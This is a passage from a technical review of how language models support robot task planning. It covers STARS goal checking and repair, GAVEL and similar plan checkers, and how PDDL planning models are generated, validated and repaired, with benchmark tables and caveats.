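Kirk and colleagues tested STARS on three simulated tasks. The robot had to put away 35 objects in the kitchen, 15 groceries and 12 items in an office. These included 58 kinds of object. The score is the share of required conditions, including closed doors and drawers, that were true at the end. The kitchen task had 40 conditions, the groceries task 18 and the office task 14.

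The researchers also tested versions of STARS with parts removed. GPT-3 produced and repaired the goals, and GPT-4 did the selection in versions that included it. The table shows task completion without human help.

| Method | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template prompting | 52.5% | 66.7% | 35.7% |
| Beam search | 50.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
| Beam search and selection | 40.0% | 66.7% | 21.4% |
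| Beam search, checks and repair | 77.5% | 77.8% | 64.3% |
| All of STARS | 77.5% | 94.4% | 92.9% |

Collecting more goals didn't help on its own, because most of the extra goals were unusable and the agent had no way to pick out the usable ones. Having GPT-4 choose among unchecked goals didn't help either. GPT-4 could judge which goal sounded sensible, but its prompt didn't list the words the agent knew or the objects it could see.

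The checks and repairs made the biggest difference. In the office, beam search alone gave the agent a usable goal for only three of the 12 objects, and adding checks and repairs raised this to all 12. Kirk and colleagues never tested repairing goals separately from discarding bad ones, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, though discarding bad goals was enough in the mug example.

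Having GPT-4 select goals became useful once the agent had a list of viable ones. It added three correct conditions for the groceries and four for the office. It added none in the kitchen, where the right choice often depended on whether something was dirty or empty. The three extra sentences about dirty dishes, empty bottles and the pantry supplied that context and brought completion in the kitchen to 92.5%.

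Kirk and colleagues also sorted all the goals that STARS collected.

| Goals collected | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not viable | Over 70% | 58% | 85% |
| Viable and what the user wanted | 13% | 14% | 5% |

The rest were viable but either unreasonable or different from what this user wanted. These figures make GPT-3 look worse than it was, because beam search is designed to collect less likely answers. In the kitchen, STARS collected 368 goals, compared with 93 for template prompting. Some failures were also due to wording. In the office, GPT-3 wrote "desk drawers" when the agent's only term for those objects was "drawers".

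With its wide search, STARS produced at least one goal that the user wanted for every kitchen object, including the 20 for which template prompting had found none. Every goal that the agent used in the kitchen was at least reasonable for some user, so the remaining failures there came mostly from missing information about this kitchen and this user, which more checking of the same kind couldn't supply.

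### The cost to the user and in computing

When a person answered questions, template prompting and STARS both completed all three tasks, but STARS required less effort from the person. Each cell gives the figure for template prompting, then for STARS.

| Measure | Kitchen | Groceries | Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words from the person | 403 / 127 | 92 / 44 | 184 / 60 |
| Times the person spoke | 92 / 65 | 29 / 22 | 41 / 22 |
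| Suggestions accepted | 33% / 69% | 62% / 94% | 18% / 73% |

The word counts include the instructions that named each task and its parts, which took 76 words in the kitchen and 28 in each of the other tasks. Excluding those instructions, the number of words the person supplied fell from 327 to 51 in the kitchen, from 64 to 16 for the groceries, and from 156 to 32 in the office. In the kitchen and grocery tasks, all the remaining words were "yes" or "no". In the office, the person also had to describe one goal.

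The number of interruptions fell less than the number of words. The agent still asked 51 questions about 35 kitchen objects, and a person had to be there to answer them. But it could later repeat each task without asking the person or the language model again.

STARS used three to six times as many tokens as template prompting. In the kitchen, it used about 140,000 tokens, or around 4,000 per object, compared with 41,000 for template prompting. Much of the increase came from beam search, which ran again for every repair.

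### How far to trust the STARS results

Kirk and colleagues tested STARS in simulation, using models that are now old and one layout for each task. They ran most versions only once. They ran the full system without a person ten times per task, and the standard deviation of the scores was only about two percentage points. The results were therefore repeatable in the same room, but they provide no evidence about other rooms, because the agent sent GPT-3 the same initial prompt for a given object in every run.

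The researchers also decided what counted as correct, based on one assumed user with fixed preferences, who wanted a steak knife from the counter washed but a corkscrew from the counter put straight in the drawer. Another household might disagree. The 92.5% result is especially favourable because the researchers wrote the three extra sentences after studying the agent's mistakes in the same kitchen.

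Some conditions were probably met without the robot doing anything. In the office, the version with beam search and selection used only one goal but met three of the 14 conditions. The other two were presumably that the filing cabinet and the drawer were closed, which they would have been if nobody had opened them. The percentages therefore slightly overstate how many objects the robot put away, although this affects every version.

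The most general weakness of the checks is that they depend on the robot's own knowledge. In the mug example, the agent rejected two good goals. One was to put the mug in the cabinet and close the cabinet, which failed only because the agent's word for a cabinet was "cupboard". The other was to have the mug in the cupboard and the dish rack empty. The agent applied "empty" only to things that hold liquid, so it concluded that a rack could never be empty.

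The checks also let through goals that made little sense, such as putting the mug in a drawer or leaving it in the rack, because the agent could test only whether a goal was possible. A physical robot would also make perception errors. If its camera missed the cupboard, the agent would reject the right goal, and the repair prompt would push the language model towards a wrong one.

### Similar checks on newer models

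There appears to be no direct replication of STARS with a newer model. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025), co-written by one of the designers of STARS, describes the same group's next robot project. The plan is still for the agent to verify a language model's answers against its own knowledge, but the project had done little work on connecting the agent to a language model.

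Newer models still make mistakes that a check could catch. In *Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested ten vision-language models, which received feedback as they acted but had to make every decision themselves. Success on 157 planning tasks ranged from 19.1% for two open Qwen models to 80.3% for OpenAI's Astra. On tasks that required control of a robot arm or gripper, the highest success rate was 47.8%, from Claude Opus 5.5.

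*GAVEL* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent test of checking and repair. The system stores the scene as a graph of objects and relations, along with the preconditions and effects of nine actions. A language model writes a plan, and the system steps through it on the graph, stopping at the first action whose preconditions don't hold. It also checks whether the plan reaches the goal, closes any container it opens and switches off dangerous appliances.

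STARS sends each repairable fault back to the language model, but GAVEL first tries to fix the plan without the model. If the robot is too far away to grasp an object, GAVEL inserts a step to go there. If the object is in a closed container, GAVEL adds steps to go to the container and open it. It prompts the language model for a new plan only when the action rules don't determine the correction.

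Wang and colleagues compared these approaches on 100 simulated household tasks, whose reference plans averaged about 12 actions. Each cell gives the success rate, then the average number of queries to the language model.

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 21.8% / 1 | 41.2% / 1 |
| Faults returned to the model | 55.4% / 3.4 | 76.4% / 2.7 |
| Faults fixed by the program | 67.7% / 1 | 76.2% / 1 |
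| Both | 88.8% / 1.7 | 91.8% / 1.5 |

Returning faults to the model helped a lot, which supports the idea behind STARS. But fixing the faults directly worked at least about as well with fewer queries, and combining the two methods worked best. A small model may fail to correct a mistake even when the prompt identifies it, or may make a new mistake while correcting it. This resembles GPT-3's replacement of the missing cabinet with a drawer.

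GAVEL also helped stronger models. On 100 instructions that combined several tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 24.6% of the time alone and 99.2% with GAVEL, while Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 38.6% to 99.4%. Planning took almost no extra time for either model, so the program probably fixed nearly all their faults without needing another plan. The models scored low alone partly because the test required them to write the whole plan in advance, so they couldn't react to a failed step.

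The near-perfect scores also depend on favourable conditions. The program had correct rules for every action, and the simulator didn't test whether an arm could reach an object or avoid a collision. The instructions stated what the user wanted, so the system didn't have to infer where a mug belonged. Checking a plan doesn't help much if the program has misinterpreted the task. When GAVEL failed with Qwen3-8B on the full set of 500 instructions, the most common cause was misidentifying the objects that the instruction mentioned.

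Other systems check the movements themselves. *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics* (2026) describes a program that receives several possible movements from a language model, rejects any that the robot's joints can't perform and runs the best of the rest. If none passes, the program tells the model why, much like a STARS repair prompt. *SHRIMP* (2026) corrects some physical faults directly. If a plan from GPT-5.1 would leave the gripper too far from an object, SHRIMP uses the position from its object tracker instead. If the arm would hit something on the way, SHRIMP raises the arm's path.

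### When the checker is also a model

A programmer can't write rules in advance for every object in every home. *PerceptTwin* (Gauthier, Morin and Paull, 2026) therefore uses a language model to decide what the robot can do with each object it has detected, such as picking it up, opening it or slicing it. The system builds a simulation of the room from the robot's map and tests plans there before the robot moves.

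The rules for each type of action are still fixed. For instance, opening something requires a free hand, so a plan that picks up the mug before opening the cupboard would fail in the simulation and produce an error message. A second language model then compares the room before and after the plan and judges whether the result is safe and matches the request. If the task is to prepare the vegetables and the plan slices only one of the two, the second model can reject the result even if every action succeeds.

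Feedback from the simulation raised the success of plans from three GPT-5 models by about 39% on average. But the check is less independent than one based on human-written rules. If the language model wrongly marks the dish rack as something the robot can pick up, the simulation will allow a plan that moves it.

*Playful Agentic Robot Learning* (2026) uses a vision-language model to compare a plan with the robot's camera image. The model checks for planned objects that aren't in the image, drawers that are already open, and steps in an impossible order, such as closing a container before putting something in it. A checker like this could probably recognise that the "cabinet" in a plan is the cupboard in the picture, which STARS couldn't do, but it could also misread the picture.

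When models reviewed their own work in tests by Huang and colleagues in 2026, they corrected some errors but also changed some correct judgements to wrong ones. Repairing a faulty program was not always enough either, since the repaired program could run without completing the task.

Even a reliable check on whether each action can run would miss mistakes that show up only later, which *SIMMER* (Lu, Zhang and Zhang, 2026) calls latent failures. *SIMMER* tested six language models on kitchen plans, using a simulator with 77 actions, 262 objects and human-reviewed rules. No model produced error-free plans more than 17% of the time. Up to 56% of the plans contained latent failures, most of which led to results that the robot couldn't undo.

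SIMMER finds such failures because its rules cover later consequences as well as what each action requires. A robot could have a rule against storing dirty mugs with clean ones, but Kirk and colleagues' kitchen robot couldn't apply it directly because its sensors couldn't tell the two apart.

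## Turning a description into a formal planning model

GAVEL and SIMMER can catch faulty plans because each contains rules about what every action requires and what it changes. PDDL is the standard notation for such rules. Once a task is written in PDDL, a planner can search for the steps and a validator can check them without querying a language model again. Someone still has to write the rules, and researchers have spent several years testing how much of that work a language model can do.

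### How PDDL describes a task

A PDDL task is written as two files. The domain file defines the object types, predicates and action schemas, which stay the same from one task to the next. A predicate is a property or relation with blanks in it, such as `(in ?i ?p)` for "item i is in place p". Filling the blanks with particular objects produces a fact, such as `(in mug rack)`. An action schema also has blanks, and it lists an action's preconditions and effects. The problem file gives a single task's objects, starting state and goal.

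This schema covers putting something away:

```
(:action put-in
  :parameters (?i - item ?p - place)
  :precondition (and (holding ?i) (open ?p))
  :effect (and (in ?i ?p) (hand-empty)
               (not (holding ?i))))
```

When the mug and the cupboard fill the blanks, the robot may act if it is holding the mug and the cupboard is open. Afterwards, the mug is in the cupboard and the hand is empty. The last line removes the fact that the robot is holding the mug, a change that people would assume but that the model has to state explicitly. Without it, a plan could have the robot put the same mug in a second cupboard.

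The full set of actions below assumes that the robot can reach both the rack and the cupboard from where it stands.

| Action | Preconditions | Facts added | Facts deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open place | Place closed, hand empty | Place open | Place closed |
| Pick up item | Item in place, place open, item graspable, hand empty | Holding item | Item in place, hand empty |
| Put item in place | Holding item, place open | Item in place, hand empty | Holding item |
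| Close place | Place open, place has a door, hand empty | Place closed | Place open |

The problem file for the mug needs only a few lines:

```
(:objects mug - item  rack cupboard - place)
(:init (in mug rack) (graspable mug) (open rack)
       (closed cupboard) (has-door cupboard) (hand-empty))
(:goal (and (in mug cupboard) (closed cupboard)))
```

A state $s$ is the set of facts that are true at one moment, and any fact outside the set counts as false. Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher (2026), in *LLM-Only PDDL Domain Repair with Open-Weight Models*, set out the standard rule for applying an action. The action can run if $s$ contains every fact it requires and none that it forbids (the mug's actions forbid none). The next state is then

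$$s' = (s \setminus \text{deleted facts}) \cup \text{added facts}$$

When the robot puts the mug in the cupboard, the rule deletes "holding mug" and adds "mug in cupboard" and "hand empty". All other facts carry over, so the rule doesn't need to include the fact that the cupboard stays open.

A simple planner applies this rule to every action that can run in the starting state, then repeats this from each new state. Two actions can run at the start. If the robot picks up the mug first, it can only put it back in the rack, because opening the cupboard requires an empty hand. If it opens the cupboard first, it can then pick up the mug, put it away and close the door.

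This search has only six reachable states, but 35 independent true-or-false facts allow $2^{35}$ combinations, or about 34 billion. Practical planners therefore estimate how far each state is from the goal and explore the most promising states first.

### Planning, translating and writing the rules

Researchers have given language models three different jobs involving PDDL, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

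| Job | What the model receives | What the model writes |
|---|---|---|
| Plan directly | Domain and problem files, or the same information in English | The steps |
| Translate one problem | Domain file and a description of the problem | Objects, starting state and goal |
| Write the action model | Descriptions of the actions | Predicates, preconditions and effects |

Language models used to be poor at planning directly, which was an important reason to pair them with planners, but that reason has weakened. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, gave models the PDDL files for 360 new tasks in eight domains from a planning competition. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner solved 234. GPT-5 solved 205 and GPT-3.5 solved none. When the researchers replaced every meaningful name with a random string, Gemini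 3.1 Pro still solved 231.

Planners still need far less computing power than the language models, running on a single processor core and often for only seconds. A sound planner also returns only plans that are valid under its planning model, whereas Corrêa and colleagues had to use a validator to discard the language models' invalid plans. That validator needed a correct PDDL model too, so planning directly with a language model still requires one when the robot's plan must be verified.

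### Translating one problem at a time

*LLM+P* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) is the best-known system for translating single problems. It assumes that an expert has already written the domain file. GPT-4 receives a description of a new problem and one worked example from the same domain, then writes the problem file. The planner Fast Downward then finds the steps. The table gives the percentage of 20 tasks in each domain that ended in a valid plan.

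| Domain | GPT-4 plans | GPT-4 translates, planner plans |
|---|---|---|
| Barman (mixing cocktails) | 0% | 100% |
| Blocksworld (restacking blocks) | 30% | 90% |
| Floortile (painting floor patterns) | 0% | 0% |
| Grippers (carrying objects between rooms) | 50% | 100% |
| Storage (moving crates with hoists) | 25% | 85% |
| Termes (building towers) | 0% | 20% |
| Tyreworld (changing tyres) | 15% | 90% |

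Most failures came from missing or wrong facts in the problem file. In Floortile, GPT-4 left out which tiles were next to each other, so the robots had no route across the floor. Without the worked example, LLM+P solved no problems in any domain. In one blocks problem, GPT-4 wrote `(empty)` where the example used `(arm-empty)`, and a planner treats these as unrelated predicates even though a person would understand either one.

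The researchers also tried LLM+P on a real one-gripper robot that had to put a mustard bottle in the pantry and throw away a soup can. The planner had the robot carry the bottle part of the way, put it down beside the can, throw the can away and pick the bottle up again. This plan had a cost of 22, compared with 31 for GPT-4's own plan, in which the robot delivered the bottle first and then went back for the can.

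Newer models translate goals well. Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested models on informal goals written by video game testers. Every model was correct more than 92% of the time, and the best reached 96%. Help with the goal is often enough for a robot, because its sensors can supply the objects and most of the starting state.

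Vague descriptions are harder to translate. In *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, Huang and Zhang (2024) had models write both the domain and problem files and found that performance fell as the descriptions sounded more natural. A person who asks a robot to put the mug away probably won't mention that the robot's hand is empty or that the rack has no door, though the planning model may need those facts.

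Another difficulty is that a short description can require a very long problem file. For example, "there are 10,000 blocks, and the even-numbered ones form one stack" turns into thousands of lines of PDDL. In *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers*, Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2026) instead had models write a short Python program that generates the file. With this method, their strongest models stayed accurate at every problem size in the main tests. Writing the file directly took up to nearly four times as many reasoning tokens on large problems.

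The same study found that all three models it tested succeeded at most 20% of the time when planning directly with 30 blocks, but Gemini 3 Flash could still translate problems with 100 blocks perfectly. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of translation, because the planner ran out of time on large problems and Jiang and colleagues counted a correct problem file as a success even if no planner had produced a plan from it.

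### Why the action model is the hard part

When a language model translates a problem, most of the facts it needs are already in the description or visible to the robot. An action model also needs conditions that people rarely mention, such as having a free hand to open a door. The actions must also be consistent with each other. If opening the cupboard adds the fact "open" but putting the mug away requires "opened", the planner will report that the task is impossible.

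Small error rates compound here, as they do when a robot puts away many objects. The four actions for the mug have 21 preconditions and effects in total. If a language model gets each one right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it gets all of them right in $0.98^{21}$, or about 65%, of attempts. The Barman domain has 109 preconditions and effects, so at the same rate the model would get all of them right in about 11% of attempts.

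Action models also have a greater potential benefit, because a robot can reuse one in every task that involves the same actions, while a problem file is useful for only one task. The work of writing these models by hand has long kept robot builders and others from using planners more widely. Yet most research has gone into the easier job of translating problems. In *LLMs as Planning Modelers*, Tantakoun, Zhu and Muise (2025) surveyed systems that use language models to build planning models and found 30 papers on translating problems, 15 on writing action models and 15 on both.

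### Building the model with human correction

Guan, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Pre-trained Large Language Models to Construct and Utilize World Models*, had GPT-4 write action models for a simulated one-armed household robot with 22 skills and for two smaller domains. The prompt for each action contained:

- instructions and two example actions from Blocksworld
- a description of the household and the robot's body, including its single gripper
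- a short description of the action, often with some of its conditions
- the predicates defined so far

The list of predicates started empty. Whenever GPT-4 needed a new predicate, it defined one and explained it in English, and the system added it to the list for later actions. After the last action, the system ran the whole process again with the complete list, so that earlier actions could use predicates defined later. For example, on the first pass, GPT-4 might not define a predicate for whether a piece of furniture is closed until it reached the action for opening furniture.

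Graduate students who knew PDDL then marked the errors. They found 59 in GPT-4's models, of which 53 were in the household model, two in a logistics model and four in a model for changing tyres. GPT-3.5 Turbo made over 350. Only three of GPT-4's errors were in the notation, not counting simple slips that a script had already caught, and the other 56 were mistakes about the world.

One of these mistakes would have made the action for putting an object in a bowl unusable. GPT-4 required the robot to be holding the object while the object was on the furniture, but picking something up removes it from the furniture, so the robot could never meet both conditions. GPT-4 also did not account for the possibility that an object has something stacked on top of it when the robot picks it up.

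The students explained the factual errors in English, and GPT-4 corrected all 56 after 59 messages. Someone who doesn't know PDDL could in principle do the same, because the system can translate each action back into English. But the study used experts who knew what a correct model looked like, and an ordinary owner would probably miss more errors.

Guan and colleagues tested the corrected models on 27 household tasks and 21 logistics tasks.

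| Method | Household | Logistics |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 plans alone | 15% | 0% |
| GPT-4 plans, validator reports errors | 48% | 33% |
| Planner uses the corrected model | 95% | 100% |

GPT-4 received up to eight rounds of feedback for each task in the second row but often repeated the same faulty plan. The planner's few failures all came from GPT-4's translation of the goal. A current model would do much better on the first two rows, so the size of the gap is out of date.

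The planner also had weaknesses that these scores don't show. It sometimes put things in odd places, such as a knife on a toaster, because no rule prevented it. GPT-4's plans rarely did this, and they also followed requests such as bringing a fork before a plate, which the household model had no predicates to express.

### Starting from a paragraph

In their 2024 experiment, Wray and colleagues gave the language model much less to start with. Their system had to work out the possible actions from a short description of a puzzle. It was meant to produce a problem space, an older term from AI research for the possible states, the operators that change them and limits on the order of operators.

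A fixed series of prompts instructed GPT-4 to describe the starting and goal states, review that description, define the operators, and review those too. Later prompts asked for some test cases and advice for the search. The only puzzle-specific text in the prompts was the inserted description of the puzzle.

The puzzles involved measuring an amount of water with unmarked jugs. To make it harder for GPT-4 to repeat a familiar solution, the researchers mixed quarts with gallons, added a third jug, or moved the puzzle to an alien spaceship that ran on "flucotone". A single prompt was enough for the familiar versions. With a single prompt for the altered versions, GPT-4 left out the amount to transfer, but the full series of prompts produced usable definitions.

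The reviews accounted for much of the improvement. At first, GPT-4 wrote that a transfer reduces one container "by the transferred amount". After review, it gave exact results for pouring $x$ units into a container that holds $y$ and has capacity $C$:

$$x' = \max(0,\; x-(C-y)), \qquad y' = \min(C,\; y+x)$$

GPT-4 also suggested useful rules for the search, such as never undoing the previous step. On one puzzle, such rules cut Soar's search from over two million decisions to about 15,000. However, GPT-4 often advised against emptying a jug, which most interesting versions of the jug puzzle require. Its test cases were poor, and it missed obvious edge cases such as two jugs of the same size.

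The experiment shows that the idea can work but gives little evidence of how often it does. Wray and colleagues used one family of puzzles, generally ran each condition once, and translated the results into Soar by hand. A jug puzzle also has no hidden physical conditions, and its description, unlike a kitchen's, contains nearly everything that matters.

### Replacing the person with planner feedback

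LLM-DMGR, from November 2026, removes the person who corrects the model. Liu, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Domain Model Generation and Refinements for LLM-Symbolic Planning*, describe a process with three stages:

1. A language parser extracts relations from the description, such as "robot, at, room". The system adds definitions from WordNet, a dictionary database, and information about verbs from a similar resource called VerbNet.
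2. The language model writes each action. A program checks the notation, and a language model looks for inconsistencies, such as separate predicates for a "clear" tile and a "free" tile. Each action gets up to three attempts.
3. The system assembles the domain file and runs planners on one practice problem. If they all fail, two language-model agents interpret the planners' messages and debate what to change. Another combines their suggestions, and the system rewrites the actions, for up to three rounds in all.

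The researchers then tested each domain file, without further changes, on ten other problems. The table shows the average share of problems solved across ten competition domains.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 53% | 71% |
| Chain-of-thought | 86% | 84% |
| Best of the simpler methods | 89% | 86% |
| P&D-Tree | 88% | 79% |
| LLM-DMGR | 95% | 93% |

P&D-Tree, an earlier system, uses a correct reference model to guide its revisions. LLM-DMGR did better than P&D-Tree without a reference model and used less than half as many tokens. Removing any one of LLM-DMGR's three stages lowered its average by two to ten percentage points.

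However, simple prompting accounts for most of the gain over a single attempt. With DeepSeek, more than three-quarters of LLM-DMGR's lead over the best simpler method came from Barman, where LLM-DMGR solved 47% and every other method scored zero. In easy domains, LLM-DMGR may not improve results enough to justify using roughly two to three times as many tokens as chain-of-thought.

The measure of success is also lenient. Like the planner-based score in Embodied Agent Interface, it counts any plan found with the generated model as a success, even one that would fail under the correct model. To address this, Liu, Kong and colleagues had two people check what percentage of the correct preconditions and effects the generated models contained. The average was 97% or higher, but this doesn't account for wrong conditions the language model added.

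*PDDLCoder* (2026) offers a stricter test. It covers 23 domains and runs each plan in a separate simulator, so a plan fails if it works only because the planning model omits a precondition. The descriptions include the actions' names but not their parameters, preconditions or effects.

### What each method takes for granted

"Automatic" means something different in each of these studies.

| Method | Supplied in advance | Help while building the model |
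|---|---|---|
| LLM+P | The whole action model and a worked example | None |
| Guan and colleagues | Object types, and descriptions of each action with some conditions | A validator and PDDL experts |
| Wray and colleagues | A paragraph about the problem | People who translate the result into Soar |
| P&D-Tree | Action names, parameters and descriptions | A correct reference model |
| LLM-DMGR | Action names, parameters, descriptions of what changes, and a practice problem | Planners |

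*Model Space Reasoning as Search in Feedback Space for Planning Domain Generation* (2026) assumes another kind of help, namely sample problems with their plans and landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point.

Even in LLM-DMGR, the tested models had more help than the table suggests. The English descriptions they received left out explicit lists of preconditions and effects, but language models had written them from correct PDDL models, and people had checked them by hand. The competition domains are public, so the tested models may have seen them in training. Someone building a new robot would have neither advantage, and nobody has shown that these scores carry over to that situation.

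### When a formal model is worth the cost

A formal model makes most sense for a robot that uses the same actions in many different tasks, especially if plans are long or mistakes have serious consequences. Correcting one action then improves every later plan that uses it. Some planners can also prove that a goal is impossible by checking every reachable state, at least in small problems. The language models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested rarely recognised impossible tasks. For a short, harmless errand, a strong language model that chooses one step at a time and looks at the result may be good enough without a formal model.

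Basic PDDL represents movement poorly because each fact is either true or false. In the mug's model, `(graspable mug)` leaves out the angle of the handle, the position of the arm and the plates in the way. Robots that plan this way need a separate motion planner to find a path for the arm. If it can't find one, the robot can't carry out the symbolic plan, even though the plan obeys every rule. Extensions of PDDL can represent numbers and time, but most work on generating planning models with language models has avoided them.

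The basic form also assumes that the robot knows every relevant fact at the start. Guan and colleagues made this assumption, so their robot would have to explore the whole house before planning. A robot that hasn't looked inside the cupboard doesn't know whether there is room for the mug. Some systems in the survey by Tantakoun and colleagues deal with missing facts by planning for several possible situations, or by planning to gather information first, and then updating the problem file.

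Each action in basic PDDL has one guaranteed result. *PDDL-ART* (2026), which builds a model from a single demonstration, has the same restriction. In such a model, picking up a mug always works, but a real gripper sometimes drops it. Replanning helps only if the robot's sensors detect the mug on the floor and the robot has an action for picking it up from there.

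## Finding and repairing errors in a formal planning model

Some errors in a planning model make a task look easier than it is. Suppose a language model wrote the actions for the mug task but left out the precondition that a place must be open before the robot can put an item in it. The planner still finds a plan, but one with two steps instead of four, in which the robot picks up the mug and puts it in the cupboard. Both parts of the goal are then true in the model, because the mug is in the cupboard and the cupboard, which was closed at the start, was never opened.

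A validator then checks the plan against the same model's rules. The faulty model requires only that the robot be holding the mug before the second step, and it is, so the validator accepts the plan. When the robot carries out the plan in the kitchen, it pushes the mug against a closed door.

### What each check can catch

The simplest check is a parser, which rejects a file with a missing bracket or a misplaced keyword. A conformance checker also rejects names that the domain file does not declare and facts with the wrong number of objects. Neither program can determine whether the facts are true.

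Running a planner is a stronger test, because a plan exists only if the actions, starting state and goal fit together. If the problem file doesn't state that the robot's hand is empty, no action can run and the planner fails. But this test catches only errors that make a task too hard. It misses the precondition that made the mug's task too easy, as well as goals that are already true. If the goal is for the mug to be in the rack and it is already there, the planner succeeds with an empty plan. The planner can also fail when the model has no errors, because the task is impossible or the planner ran out of time.

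Validating a plan against a model adds little if a planner produced the plan from that same model. Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, ran a planner and then the standard validator, VAL, in about 1,400 trials. In every setting, the share of files with a valid plan was the same as the share with any plan. Validation is more useful when a language model wrote the plan, or when the validator has a separate model known to be correct. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues had such models because they started from correct PDDL files and used GPT-5 to turn them into English descriptions.

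Comparing a generated model with a correct one would reveal the missing precondition immediately, but this check is mainly useful for research, because a builder who already has a correct model doesn't need a language model to write another.

Test plans require less. A person writes a few plans that must succeed and a few that must fail, and marks the step at which each bad plan should fail. For the mug, the usual four steps must succeed. A plan that picks up the mug and puts it straight into the closed cupboard must fail at the second step.

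| Error in the mug's model | Parser and conformance checker | Planner | Validator using the same model | Test plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fact uses the undeclared name "opened" | Caught | Not reached | Not reached | Not reached |
| The starting state omits "hand empty" | Missed | Caught | No plan to check | Caught by a plan that must succeed |
| The goal has the mug in the rack | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught by a plan that must succeed |
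| Putting an item away doesn't require an open place | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught by a plan that must fail |
| Picking up an item doesn't delete "hand empty" | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught by a plan that must fail |

The four-step plan runs under both the correct model and the model without the precondition, so it can't show which one is right. Because a missing precondition can only allow more plans, only a plan that should fail can expose it. Such plans are harder to collect than working ones, which a robot's successful runs provide in large numbers. Somebody has to think of the failing plans, unless the robot discovers them by acting.

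### Files that are valid but wrong

*Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known measurement of the gap between valid notation and correct meaning. It pairs 145,918 English descriptions with correct problem files in three domains: stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and painting floor tiles. A language model receives the domain file and a description, and writes the problem file.

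Two files can describe the same problem in different ways, so comparing their text would be too strict. The benchmark's program compares their meaning in three steps:

1. It turns the starting state and goal of each file into graphs that link objects to the facts about them.
2. It adds any fact that must be true whenever the robot reaches the goal. For the mug, one such fact is that the hand is empty, because the only item is in the cupboard.
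3. It looks for a way to pair the objects in one file with those in the other so that the graphs match.

Of the files GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% could be parsed and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right problem. Gemma 2 27B had the best result, with 34.2% correct after further training on the benchmark's examples.

These figures make the models' interpretation of the descriptions look somewhat worse than it was. The models often assigned types such as "block" to objects, although the domain files for blocks and balls used no types. Accuracy rose sharply when Zuo and colleagues ignored this mistake.

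The figures are also out of date, but *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, still cites the range from 24.8% to 34.2% as evidence that writing specifications is the bottleneck in making agents safe. Rosa and colleagues tested newer models on about 60 of the benchmark's problems, allowing up to two repairs for each. The table shows how many files had the correct meaning.

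| Model | Without an example | With one example |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 27% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93% | 98% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 100% |

Strong models have nearly solved this version of the task. It is fairly easy because the models receive a correct domain file and many of the descriptions closely follow the structure of the answer. The problems have also been public since 2024.

Scores were much lower on problems that involve time or quantities such as fuel. Without a worked example, the system accepted 98% of GPT-5.5's files for these problems, but only 7% matched the reference. This comparison was stricter and could reject a reasonable file, for instance one that minimised a different quantity. On a separate set of delivery and satellite problems, one worked example raised GPT-5.5's match rate from 67% to 98%, while the system accepted every file with or without the example.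 Many of the mismatches without the example were probably differences in convention.

### Returning a planner's errors to the language model

LLM-DMGR uses planners' messages to revise action models, and *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to problem files. In one delivery task, the language model listed the package, the truck and the locations but left out a connection between two of the locations. The file parsed, but the truck had no way to move. The system turned the planner's failure into an instruction to make a small edit, and the language model added the connection. The loop stops when the planner finds a plan or after five rounds.

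The researchers generated about 460,000 solvable problems in 13 domains. They trained four models on some of these problems and tested them on 1,000 others. The table gives the percentage of parseable files that a planner could solve.

| Model | Original | After training | After training, with planner feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.7% | 80.1% | 80.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 24.8% | 77.2% | 78.9% |
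| DeepSeek-R1 7B | 32.4% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37.5% | 29.7% | 37.6% |

For the three smaller models, training produced most of the improvement, and feedback added between 0.6 and 3.7 points. Training made GPT-OSS-20B worse, and feedback only brought it back to where it had started. The comparison doesn't show how much feedback would help a model without the training. Even with feedback, planner success was only about 42% on large problems with around 40 objects.

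A file that the planner can solve may still be wrong. The loop ends as soon as the planner succeeds, so a language model could also end it by inventing a road or deleting part of the goal. Feedback hardly changed how closely the files matched the correct ones. The overlap in facts went from 82.5% to 82.8% for Llama and from 81.2% to 80.8% for Qwen. The mug's missing precondition would never trigger the loop, because the planner finds a plan on its first try.

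Rosa and colleagues tried to catch solvable but wrong files by adding a critic, a language model that compares the English description with the generated file. They checked 24 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 13. The critic had accepted three files that misrepresented the task and rejected eight faithful ones.

Unreliable criticism can make good planning files worse. On the delivery and satellite problems, 67% of GPT-4.1-mini's files matched the reference before repair, but only 57% did afterwards. Repair almost never lowered the match in the runs with GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, so the problem may mostly affect weak models.

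### Repairing the actions

In August 2026, Karimi Bavandpour and Bercher compared two ways of correcting mistakes in a planning model's actions. They used 12 planning-competition domains in which an earlier project had randomly added or removed preconditions and effects. Each domain came with plans that must succeed and plans that must fail. A repair is a set of edits, each of which adds or removes one precondition or effect.

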